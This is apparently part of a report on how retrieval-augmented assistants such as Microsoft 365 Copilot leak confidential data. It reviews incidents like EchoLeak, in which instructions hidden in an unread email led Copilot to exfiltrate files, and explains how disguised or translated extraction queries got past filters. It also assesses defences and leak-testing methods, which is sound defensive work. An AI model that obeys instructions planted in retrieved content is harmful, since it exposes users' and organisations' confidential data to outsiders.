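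| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Instructions hidden in an email | The recipient's mail, files and chats | The outsider who sent the email |
| Audit log gap (August 2025) | Logging error | Files, without a record in the log | The user who asked |
| Confidential mail bug (February 2026) | Faulty filter | Labelled messages in two mail folders | The user who wrote them |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Crafted link | Mail, calendar entries and indexed files | The attacker who made the link |
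| CoSnitch (2026) | Crafted link | Connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar data | The attacker who made the link |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Instructions hidden in an email | Confidential data available to Copilot | The outsider who sent the email |

### Permissions set too widely

Unlike Tom's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to return only what the user has permission to view. If Tom's company used it, he could get Maria's file only if a safeguard failed or someone had given him access, perhaps without realising it.

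The best-known example of the second problem is a fictional sketch, described in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). An employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file that was not meant to be shared and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. Such "oversharing" is a real problem, and Microsoft calls it one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Company-wide sites, public links and outdated group memberships often let employees open files they were not meant to see.

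Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, argues that these mistakes used to matter less because finding the files took a lot of effort. An assistant removes most of that effort. Bargury also told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. This is plausible, but Bargury named no company and gave no count, and Zenity sells software for controlling agents.

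A survey by the software vendor CoreView likewise shows concern rather than incidents. Palmer (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. NHS England encourages health organisations that adopt Copilot to check which data it may use.

Oversharing is also where ordinary phrasing could matter most. If every employee has access to a restructuring file, one version of Brenda's question might retrieve it and another might not. An incident report would probably still list permissions as the cause, because they allowed the access. The disclosure could also have depended on wording, but the report would not show that.

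### A filter that missed two folders

Companies can label an email or document as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, these policies failed for messages in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" in an advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

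Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and, according to The Stack, started deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. It was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. Microsoft later described the fix as a configuration update for enterprise customers worldwide.

In the same statement, Microsoft said that the bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is credible because the users had written the messages themselves. By this report's definitions, the bug therefore caused neither an exposure nor a leak, although Copilot processed mail that the company had instructed it to exclude.

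Public incident lists can give a different impression. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) states that the bug led to privacy breaches, though the entry is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official views. Someone counting leaks from such entries would probably count this bug as one.

A filter that withholds a document's contents can still reveal that the document exists. Office365ITPros tested Copilot after the fix by sending a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking about the project. Copilot withheld the contents but replied that it had found an internal reference. That reply is harmless when the person asking wrote the message. If an assistant gave it to someone without access, it would confirm the document's existence, which is what a membership inference attack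 tries to find out.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved documents

An attacker who can't query an assistant may still be able to send it text. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An outsider could email hidden instructions to a Copilot user and have Copilot collect data from the user's internal files. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the user didn't have to click anything.

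Copilot failed to separate instructions from data. It put the email and the user's question in the same prompt, so the generator could follow a command in the email as if the user had typed it. Microsoft had defenses against such attacks at several points, but Aim's researchers bypassed all of them.

Checking the user's permissions doesn't prevent this, because the user is entitled to the files even though the attacker is not. In *Position*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice using an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. If the system checks only Alice's permissions, instructions in Bob's email can bring her confidential documents into the reply. In the leak formula, "confidential" therefore has to be defined relative to everyone who could receive the output, not only the person asking.

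Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the repair before Aim published the flaw on 11 June. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. In both assessments, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. They differ on whether the damage could spread beyond Copilot and whether the attacker could alter data.

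Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers. The vulnerability record also lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that entry three days after publication, so it provides little information about anything discovered later.

The same team, now part of Cato Networks, found three more flaws of this kind in 2026, which Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak* on 3 December. Each attack began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when the user next asked an ordinary work question, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The data could then leave through an image request, a generated document or code that Copilot ran. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers.

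Administrators can now also address the first step of such attacks. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting from August 2026 that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. The setting is off by default.

The user's wording could affect these attacks, because Copilot can follow the instructions in a malicious email only if the user's question retrieves that email. But an attacker has good reason to write an email that many different questions would retrieve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes EchoLeak as working "without relying on specific user behavior". Rephrasing a question might delay such an attack, but it would be a poor defence.

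SearchLeak and CoSnitch, both found by the security company Varonis, used a link instead of an email. SearchLeak combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reported that one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft domain could have let an attacker steal mail, calendar entries and files. In CoSnitch, opening a link made the consumer version of Copilot run an attacker's prompt. The prompt's wording mattered, but the attacker chose it deliberately. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, according to Breached.company, which found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

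### A request that changed the log

The case closest to prompt sensitivity involved Copilot's audit log, which companies use to find out who has opened which files, including through Copilot. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the usual record. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that asking Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its summary was enough to cause this.

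Such a request is not a rewording in the sense used here, because a summary with a link and one without are different outputs. The wording also gave the user no additional information and affected only the evidence left afterwards.

The flaw matters for accidental leaks because users could trigger it without meaning to hide anything. Korman found it while trying to produce log entries for a product test. An employee who happened to ask for a short summary with no links could have left the same gap in the log. Bargury had reported the problem about a year earlier, so some companies' records may have been incomplete for a long time.

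Microsoft classified the flaw as important and completed the fix in August 2025. It didn't assign a vulnerability number, and it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirms the fix. The entry in the AI Incident Database (2025) is based only on Korman's own post. Without that post, the public record might not include the case.

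### Why accidental leaks through phrasing would seldom be reported

Bhatt and colleagues write that assistants can unintentionally disclose confidential data during routine work, such as drafting emails. They don't document an incident caused by phrasing, and several obstacles could keep such a leak from becoming public.

First, somebody has to notice the disclosure. If the assistant tells Tom that "one engineer" took nine weeks of medical leave, he may assume the example comes from a public guide. Even if he realises the engineer is Maria, he may prefer not to mention it.

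People can miss even a fault that affects many organisations. The Office365ITPros article's author learned from a reader's comment that the confidential mail bug had affected their own organisation. The Stack found that Microsoft's alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until BleepingComputer reported it. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and did not mention the failed filter, though *Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails* (Willing, 2026) quotes a notice that did mention the confidential label.

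Tom's administrator would then have to reproduce the answer. Suppose Tom's wording always retrieves Maria's sentence and the generator repeats it 15% of the time. If the administrator tries the exact question five times, there is a 44% chance that none of the answers includes the sentence. If Tom remembers only roughly what he typed, the administrator's version may not retrieve Maria's file. Documents added since then may also have displaced the file from the search results.

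An investigator can use logs to show that wording caused a leak only if they record the exact query, the passages that reached the generator and enough information to test another wording against the same store. A list of files referenced in an answer doesn't show which passage from a long file the generator received, and it may omit a file that influenced the answer without being cited. Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go audit logs for other vendors' AI applications for 180 days, so an investigation that starts later may have no records to examine.

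A company may keep even a confirmed leak private. If the cause was a folder shared too widely, the vendor has no product flaw to record, and the employer may see no reason to publicise its mistake. Security researchers look for attacks they can repeat on demand, and an answer that appeared once, after one employee's phrasing, would make a much weaker report. Aim's team spent about three months analysing Copilot to find EchoLeak.

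The number of public cases therefore depends on two unknowns:

expected public reports = number of leaks × chance that a leak is reported

If each leak had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, 100 leaks would produce no reports 37% of the time, and 500 leaks would produce none less than 1% of the time. But if the chance were one in 10,000, even 500 leaks would produce no reports about 95% of the time. The absence of reports is therefore some evidence against frequent leaks, but its strength depends on the chance that a leak becomes public, which nobody has measured.

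## Which measures steady the answers, and which prevent disclosure?

Training the generator on paraphrases makes its answers more consistent, and comparing answers across several phrasings makes the chosen answer more accurate. Neither controls who receives confidential data. The most dependable protection is to check permissions before retrieval, because a passage the system never searches cannot reach the generator, however someone phrases the question. Redaction and filters can reduce leaks further, but they miss some cases, and many filters are themselves sensitive to wording.

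### Rewriting the query

An operator can have a language model rewrite every query into a standard form before the search. Ideally, Tom's question and its informal version would both become "maximum length of medical leave" and retrieve the same passages. But the rewriter is also sensitive to wording, so the two versions may still produce different searches.

Other systems search with several rewritten versions of the question and merge the results, because one phrasing can find a passage that another misses. Sun and colleagues tested one such system, DMQR-RAG, with Qwen3 8B as the generator. Compared with ordinary RAG, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.2% to 54.9% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 12.3% to 23.5% on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. DMQR-RAG needs up to five searches per question instead of one.

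### Comparing answers across phrasings

CQC-RAG, which Sun and colleagues designed, searches only once and varies how the system ranks the results:

1. A language model writes four paraphrases of the question, leaving names and dates unchanged.
2. A reranker sorts the same pool of passages separately for each of the five phrasings and keeps the top five, or the top ten for questions that combine several facts.
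3. For each phrasing, the generator quotes the text that supports its answer and answers only from that text.
4. A second language model rates each answer and its quotation under all five phrasings, and the system returns the answer with the highest score.

Each rating is the second model's probability of saying "Yes, this is valid" rather than "No". If μ is the average of an answer's five ratings and v is their variance, the score is

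S = μ − 0.5 · μ · v

Suppose the second model rates "twelve weeks" at 0.9 under every phrasing, and rates "nine weeks", which comes from Maria's file, at 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The scores are then 0.90 and about 0.57, so the system answers "twelve weeks". Nearly all of this difference comes from the average ratings. Because ratings lie between 0 and 1, the variance term lowers any score by less than 0.1. CQC-RAG therefore mostly picks the answer with the best average rating, even though its design emphasises stability.

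CQC-RAG gave exactly correct answers to 59.7% of the TriviaQA questions and 32.6% of the MuSiQue questions, more than DMQR-RAG on both. On HotpotQA it did slightly worse, with 52.5% against DMQR-RAG's 54.7%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from making the generator quote its evidence. Without that step, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points on TriviaQA and 8.6 on MuSiQue. Replacing the paraphrases with random sampling from the original question lowered accuracy by only 0.5 and 0.4 points. These comparisons used single runs, and the full system's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points between runs, so the paraphrases may have contributed almost nothing. The quoting prompt also includes an instruction to answer concisely, which helps exact-match scores whether or not the model reasons better.

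The value of rating answers under several phrasings is also uncertain. Rating each answer only under its own phrasing lowered performance on MuSiQue by 1.5 points in one comparison and 6.1 points in another, although the two procedures are described almost identically.

CQC-RAG makes six generation calls per question instead of one, plus five rerankings and 25 short ratings. The five answers can be generated in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits only for the rewriting, one answer and the ratings.

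Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether two people who phrase a question differently would get the same answer. If Tom's wording retrieves a pool without the leave policy, reranking cannot add it. The method could also increase exposure. If Maria's sentence is in the pool, five rankings give it five chances to reach the generator, and answers score higher when the documents support them, even if Tom isn't allowed to read those documents.

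### Training for consistency

Con-RAG, the training method from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, changes the generator itself. For each training question, the model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases, using the passages that each paraphrase retrieved. Every answer then earns a reward:

reward = average similarity to the answers for the other five paraphrases

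Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The method measures similarity by shared words and phrases because that takes little computation. When a question has a known short answer, the model also receives a reward for matching it.

The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Consistency is the end-to-end measure described earlier, with a language model as the judge. Accuracy means exact matches for the first four datasets and correctness as judged by a language model for the last two. Those two have long answers, and Con-RAG trained for them without known answers.

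| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 91.3% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 73.6% | 37% | 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 77.8% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 72.3% | 8% | 23% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

Consistency rose on every dataset. Some of the gain in accuracy came from the model learning to answer in the expected short form. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of answers that contained the reference answer anywhere rose only from 37% to 40%. Almost all the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about 100 questions, so a change of a few points may be due to chance.

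Con-RAG trains only the generator, so the retriever can still return different passages for different paraphrases of a query. On MuSiQue, training raised agreement between answers from 69.7% to 92.7% when every paraphrase received the same passages, but agreement reached only 72.3% when each paraphrase retrieved its own.

Changes to the prompt did much less. On TriviaQA, adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning raised consistency by less than two points. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers was unreliable and lowered consistency on Natural Questions from 53.2% to 36.2%.

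Almost all of Con-RAG's extra work happens during training. The operator needs access to the model's weights, and the model has to write 24 answers for each training question. Comparing each answer with every answer to the other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so the method compares each with a random sample of three, which takes 72. After training, answering a query takes no more computation than before.

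Nobody seems to have tested Con-RAG with confidential data. If 23 of the 24 answers to Tom's question said "up to twelve weeks" and one also mentioned Maria, that answer would share fewer words with the rest and receive a lower reward. Training might therefore reduce leaks that occur only under unusual phrasings. But if all 24 answers mentioned her, they would receive a high reward for being similar.

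### When broader retrieval helps an attacker

The LeakDojo experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that a remedy for prompt sensitivity can conflict with confidentiality. They added a rewriter that turned each query into several, including a rephrasing, a narrower question and one from an opposing point of view. With the rewriter, coverage, the share of attainable passages that an attack retrieves, rose on average and varied less between attacks. A rewriter that helps Tom find the leave policy when his question is clumsy also helps an attacker reach new passages with a poorly worded query.

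They also tested a summariser, which extracts the relevant parts of the passages before the generator receives them. The table shows their results averaged over six language models. Leakage is the share of attainable passages that the answers reproduced, and faithfulness is a language model's estimate of how closely ordinary answers follow the retrieved passages.

| Collection | Measure | Reranker only | Rewriter added | Rewriter and summariser added |
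|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | Coverage | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| | Leakage | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| | Faithfulness | 75% | 64% | 35% |
| Medical articles | Coverage | 52% | 69% | 69% |
| | Leakage | 10.6% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| | Faithfulness | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Financial posts | Coverage | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| | Leakage | 20.1% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| | Faithfulness | 73% | 71% | 61% |

The rewriter raised coverage on two collections and lowered it slightly on the third. Leakage barely changed on two collections and fell a little on the financial posts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a rewriter makes retrieval easier for an attacker, but it does not show that leaks become more common, since the generator still has to comply. The effect also differs between attacks. In a separate test on the medical articles with Qwen 2.5 7B, the rewriter raised one attack's coverage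 from 15.7% to 23.9% and lowered RAG-Thief's from 44.9% to 30.4%.

The summariser reduced leakage on all three collections but also made the answers less faithful. On the scientific abstracts, it cut leakage by about nine-tenths and faithfulness by nearly half. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were exceptions on the medical articles, leaking slightly more with the summariser than without it.

The benefit for confidential data is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the leakage rate counts only closely copied text. Zhang and colleagues told their summariser to keep numbers and dates unchanged, so "nine weeks" could pass from Maria's file through the summary into the answer without counting as a leak.

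### Checking permissions before retrieval

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on defences for RAG systems. In 108 of them, the researchers reported that their defence improved protection. This is limited evidence that the defences prevent disclosure, because only 21 papers used the disclosure or reconstruction of protected content as their main measure, and only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt to the answers.

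Permission checks have an argument in their favour that doesn't depend on such tests. The system stores a list of permitted readers with each passage, and when Tom asks a question, the database searches only the passages he may read. If u is the person asking and Dᵤ is the part of the store open to that person, the earlier formula becomes

y = G(q, R(q, Dᵤ))

The formula now includes the person asking, so the retriever can return only passages from Dᵤ, the set Tom is permitted to see, whatever he types. If Maria's file is not in Dᵤ, no paraphrase, typo or optimised perturbation can expose it. An agent that searches ten times gains no extra access either, provided every search runs with Tom's permissions. Rewording can still change which of the permitted passages he gets.

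Many systems instead retrieve the top k from the whole store and check permissions afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That figure is not a leak rate, because it may include passages that reached an earlier component but were removed before the generator received them, which is not exposure in the sense used here. Even when the check removes them in time, late checking has two weaknesses. The unauthorised text passes through more software, any part of which might log or forward it. The check also leaves gaps in the top k. If two of Tom's five passages come from Maria's file, the generator has only three left, and it may miss the leave policy because that passage ranked sixth.

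Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) moved the check into the database. Liu and colleagues report that the rate at which one customer's data reached another fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A fall from about two cases to none would be weak evidence alone, but it matches what the formula predicts for a correct implementation.

Protection is weaker when a language model decides who may read what. The survey describes ARBITER, a filter by Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) that uses a language model to enforce access by job role. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.89 over 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

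### What permission checks cannot do

A permission check enforces the labels even when they are wrong. If someone gave all staff access to the HR folder, Maria's file is in Dᵤ for Tom, and the chance of a leak again depends on the prompt's wording.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of faulty labels. They removed the permission labels from 12.5% of the documents that a user was not allowed to read. When the system treated unlabelled documents as open, all of these documents got past the check, and with an extraction query the models copied long passages from 9.4–12.5% of all the forbidden documents. When the system treated unlabelled documents as closed, none got through, but the score for ordinary answers fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking unlabelled documents therefore protects against missing labels with little loss in answer score. It doesn't protect against wrong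 labels, which also let 12.5% of the forbidden documents through.

The check also does not limit what an authorized user does with the data. The HR officer can retrieve Maria's file and paste the answer into an email to Tom. Instructions hidden in a document can also exploit the officer's permissions, as EchoLeak did with those of Copilot users. A similar problem arises when users, such as subscribers to a licensed database, may read a document but not copy it. In another test, Liu and colleagues used an extraction query on documents that users were not allowed to quote, some of which they could still read. A permission check lowered the share of documents from which long passages were copied from 64–89% to 30–47%, depending on the model. The remaining copying came from the documents that users could read.

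Permissions apply to documents rather than facts. If a manager mentions Maria's illness in meeting notes that the whole team can open, even a perfect permission check will let Tom retrieve those notes. For these cases, an operator needs measures that act on the text itself.

### Similarity thresholds

With a similarity threshold, the retriever drops every passage that is not similar enough to the query, even if fewer than k remain. This helps against extraction queries that do not closely match any passage, because they no longer automatically retrieve k passages.

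A similarity threshold does little for Tom's question. In the earlier example, Maria's sentence had a similarity of 0.607 to his original wording and 0.611 to the informal one, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 with either. A threshold removes irrelevant passages, and Maria's sentence is dangerous because it is relevant. With a threshold of 0.61, only the informal wording would retrieve it, so the threshold would add another hard cutoff at which a small change of wording can alter what is retrieved.

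Thresholds also remove useful passages. Liu and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a threshold reduced copying but lowered a measure of answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13. In the survey's own test, a threshold of 0.5 lowered four models' scores for finding the correct short answer by 9 to 13 percentage points.

### Redaction

Redaction removes or rewrites confidential details before the generator receives a passage. An operator can redact documents once, when indexing them, or redact passages each time the system retrieves them.

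Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, describe a system that redacts at retrieval. The operator writes rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". During indexing, the system attaches each rule to the passages whose embeddings are most similar to it. When a query arrives, the system collects the rules attached to the retrieved passages, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and has a language model apply them. The redacting model can either replace details with placeholders or paraphrase the text:

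| Version | Text that reaches the generator |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria took nine weeks of medical leave in spring for treatment of depression. |
| Placeholders | [name] took nine weeks of medical leave in spring for treatment of [condition]. |
| Paraphrase | An employee was on leave for part of the year. |

The redacting model's prompt doesn't contain the user's query, so Tom can't use his query to stop the model from applying the rules, and anything he gets the generator to reveal has already gone through redaction. Al Masoud and colleagues state the general principle that a prompt should not combine unfiltered data with an untrusted person's unfiltered input if the output goes straight to that person. The usual RAG template combines the two. A privacy instruction in the system prompt doesn't separate them, which is one reason it lowers the leak rate but doesn't eliminate leaks.

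They report that their system improved a privacy score by up to 58% over existing approaches. The system needs at least one more language-model call per query and assumes that the documents are trustworthy. An email with hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak, would violate that assumption and put the attacker's text into the redacting model's prompt.

The query can also indirectly affect which rules the system applies. The system limits how many rules it applies at once, and that limit covers all the retrieved passages together. If a reworded query retrieves other passages with their own rules, those rules could displace the one that protects Maria's sentence. A rule may also never attach to her file if its embedding is too far from the file's.

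Other redaction methods show a similar mix of protection and loss. Liu and colleagues cite *Not All Entities Are Created Equal* (Zhu, Fei and colleagues, 2026), where replacing names and other identifiers lowered retrieval recall by up to 35%. A more selective method still had a leakage rate of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about the Enron emails. Clues also remain, so in the version with placeholders Tom can still recognise the colleague who was away for nine weeks in spring.

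### Filters on queries

An input filter blocks or cleans queries that look like attacks. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to detect extraction requests and strip them out. On the financial posts with DeepSeek-V3, the six published attacks had leakage rates of 7% to 58% without the filter and at most 2% with it. But when the researchers disguised the requests as routine tasks, leakage for the most effective attacks returned to about the level of the undefended system. The filter recognized the typical wording of extraction requests, and the disguised requests asked for the same text in different words.

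The filter's performance can also depend on the query's language. Liu and colleagues describe a test by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) in which a language model judged incoming queries. The model blocked extraction attempts in English, but leakage was 7.5% for Arabic queries and 17.5% for Swahili ones. Translating a request keeps its meaning, so the defence is itself prompt-sensitive.

Leaving a project's name out of a query can have a similar effect. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter meant to protect a company's confidential projects. The survey reports that the filter's recall fell to 74.35% when queries didn't name the project, so it missed about a quarter of the cases it should have caught. An employee who asks about "the new engine" instead of using its code name is therefore more likely to get past the filter without meaning to.

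Intent filters also cannot detect a leak caused by an innocent question. Tom's question about medical leave contains no suspicious instruction, and blocking every question like it would make the assistant useless for its main purpose. Input filters, including Hu and colleagues' detector for optimised prefixes, therefore defend against attackers but not against accidental leaks.

### Filters on answers

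An output filter examines the finished answer, so it can catch a leak whatever question caused it. Zhang and colleagues blocked answers that overlapped too much with the retrieved passages. This roughly halved the remaining leakage for most of the attacks that had used disguised requests to get past the input filter.

Such a filter looks for copied text, but an answer can disclose the same information in different words. Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. An automated attacker had three queries per document and could adapt each one to the previous answers. The output filter removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document. For each document, people also wrote three questions about its facts, and the attacker did not see these questions.

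The filter worked as designed. With Qwen3 8B, the attacker had obtained copied passages of at least 20 tokens from 72.5% of the documents, and with the filter from none. Yet the answers still revealed 48.3% of the hidden facts, compared with 60.0% without the filter. The table shows the percentage of facts recovered under several combinations of defences:

| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
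| None | 40.8 | 60.0 |
| Copy filter | 31.7 | 48.3 |
| Copy filter and instruction to summarise | 14.2 | 39.2 |
| Copy filter and permission check | 18.3 | 22.5 |
| All three | 17.5 | 27.5 |

For Qwen3 8B, adding the permission check made the largest difference. The rate stayed above zero because the attacker could still read some of the documents and the model may have already known some of the facts. With the copy filter alone, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. Models learn a great deal from Wikipedia in training, so some of the "recovered" facts may not have come from the store. The figure for scientific papers is probably a better guide for documents such as personnel files.

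The experiment was also small, with 40 documents behind each figure in the table and only 25 and 15 behind the separate figures for Wikipedia and scientific papers. The 95% confidence interval for the 48.3% runs from 36.7% to 60.8%. The filter looked more useful when people judged a separate sample of answers from Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 14B. With the filter, the share of answers that revealed a substantial part of the source fell from 50% to 19%.

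The filter's effectiveness depended heavily on the number of queries. With the filter in place, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3 8B after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A test that allowed only one query would have made the filter look almost perfect. Liu and colleagues found that 51 of the 118 papers they reviewed tested their defence with only one query.

A copy filter on Tom's assistant would block the original sentence about Maria. It would pass "Keller was away for about two months with depression", because that shares no run of eight words with her file. A filter that searches for names would catch that version, but not one that says "one engineer on your team" instead of her name. Each improvement blocks more wordings, but the assistant could still state the same fact in many others.

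### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a system outputs. Take two stores that are identical except that one contains Maria's record, and let A be any set of possible answers. The system has ε-differential privacy if

P(answer in A, with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in A, without it)

and the same holds with the two stores exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn about whether the record is there or what it says. At ε = 0.1, her record can change the probability of any answer by at most about 11%. At ε = 10, it can multiply the probability by about 22,000. An answer with a one in 100,000 chance without her record could then have a 22% chance with it.

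Systems achieve differential privacy by adding a measured amount of randomness. The system of Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), which Liu and colleagues include in their review, chooses each next token by vote and adds random noise to the voting. If each vote comes from a separate group of passages, one passage can influence only one vote, and the noise hides whether that vote was cast.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for every query, so no choice of wording can break it. Among the other measures, only permission checks are comparably unaffected by phrasing, but their result depends on who is asking. A permission check keeps Maria's file from Tom and gives it to the HR officer in full, while differential privacy hides the details of her record from both.

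Differential privacy also protects only the unit its designers chose. If that unit is one document and Maria's illness appears in ten, the limit on privacy loss for all ten together is 10ε. A fact that everyone's records share gets no protection, because the remaining records still support it after one is removed.

Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so ten answers at ε = 1 amount to ε = 10. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks a separate budget for each document and permanently stops retrieving a document when its budget runs out. According to Liu and colleagues, this let the system answer hundreds of queries at an ε of about 10, where simple addition would have given about 1,000. However, the assistant gradually loses access to documents. An ε of 10 is also a weak formal guarantee, though actual leakage may be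 far below the worst case it allows.

The survey's other examples show how much the loss of quality depends on the design. One method that adds noise to the generator's token probabilities made the text unusable at an ε between 0.01 and 0.05. Abouelenein and Torki (2026) instead applied differential privacy when building the store. This reduced the accuracy of a membership inference attack from 70.2% to 53.6% (guessing would presumably give 50%) and lowered task accuracy by 2.6%.

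Differential privacy suits questions whose answers draw on many records, such as how long employees usually stay on medical leave. Tom's question is different because the twelve-week limit may appear in only one document, and differential privacy would hide that document's contents as thoroughly as it hides Maria's file. The operator would have to keep the leave policy in a separate public store and search it without adding noise.

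## How can a system be tested for leaks that depend on wording?

An operator can plant invented secrets in a copy of the document store, ask about each one in several wordings as a user who shouldn't have access to it, and check which answers reveal it. The most useful result is the share of secrets that leak under at least one wording, because an average over all queries can make a serious problem look small. The test must also include questions from users who are entitled to the secrets, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

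### Planting the secrets

Testing with invented secrets is safer than testing with real ones and gives clearer results. If an invented secret leaks, nobody is harmed, and the operator knows it came from the store because the model cannot have learned it in training. Invented secrets can also be published so that other researchers can repeat the test. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that publishing real secrets for this purpose would violate someone's privacy.

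Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, planted a unique email address with a made-up domain in each of 50 documents. The addresses existed nowhere else, so a program could count leaks by looking for exact matches. They sent 50 queries, most of them aimed at email addresses and other identifiers, and ran the procedure three times. The answers revealed 53 of a possible 150 addresses without a defence, and none with a defence that replaced names and addresses with stand-ins.

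They also read the code of each defence and found a fault in their own benchmark. Three defences added noise to the retrieval scores, but the code that should have changed the answer was an unfinished stub that returned the text unchanged. These defences made membership inference less successful but had little effect on the email addresses in the answers. Before testing a defence, an operator should therefore confirm that it is active at the step the test measures.

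The result of a leak test also depends on the type of secret. In *PrivDrift*, Maldonado Romero (2026) had users mention a private detail early in 1,000 conversations and later asked three models to repeat it. The models revealed email addresses in 57–81% of answers and phone numbers in 46–71%, but credit card numbers in at most 4% and US social security numbers in at most 6%. The details were already in the conversation, so retrieval played no part. A test that planted only card numbers would make these models look far safer than they are.

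For Tom's company, the planted secrets should resemble what the HR drive contains, such as diagnoses, warnings and salaries in the usual letter templates. One file might say that an invented engineer, Nora Lind, took eleven weeks of medical leave for a slipped disc. The operator records that only HR officers may read the file and stores it with the same permissions as the real files, so the test also catches faulty permissions.

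### Asking, rewording and repeating

For each secret, the operator writes an innocent question and a probing one. "How long can I stay on medical leave?" is innocent because a good answer doesn't require Nora's file. "Which engineers have been off sick this year?" is probing. The operator rewords both, checks that the meaning hasn't changed, and sends them from the account of someone like Tom. The test should allow follow-ups to probing questions, since the attacker in Liu and colleagues' test succeeded mostly on the third query. The operator then uses an HR officer's account to ask for the secret directly, also in several wordings.

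For every query, the operator logs the answer and the passages that reached the generator. In a fixed pipeline with repeatable retrieval, these logs also save work, because a wording that doesn't retrieve Nora's file cannot leak it. The operator can run one search per wording and generate repeated answers only for the wordings that retrieve the file. If an agent chooses its own searches, the operator has to repeat both the search and the answer for every wording.

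Detecting rare leaks requires running the same prompt many times. If a wording causes a leak in 10% of runs, it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt but judges each prompt by its majority result. By that standard, a question that revealed Nora's illness in three runs out of twenty would count as safe.

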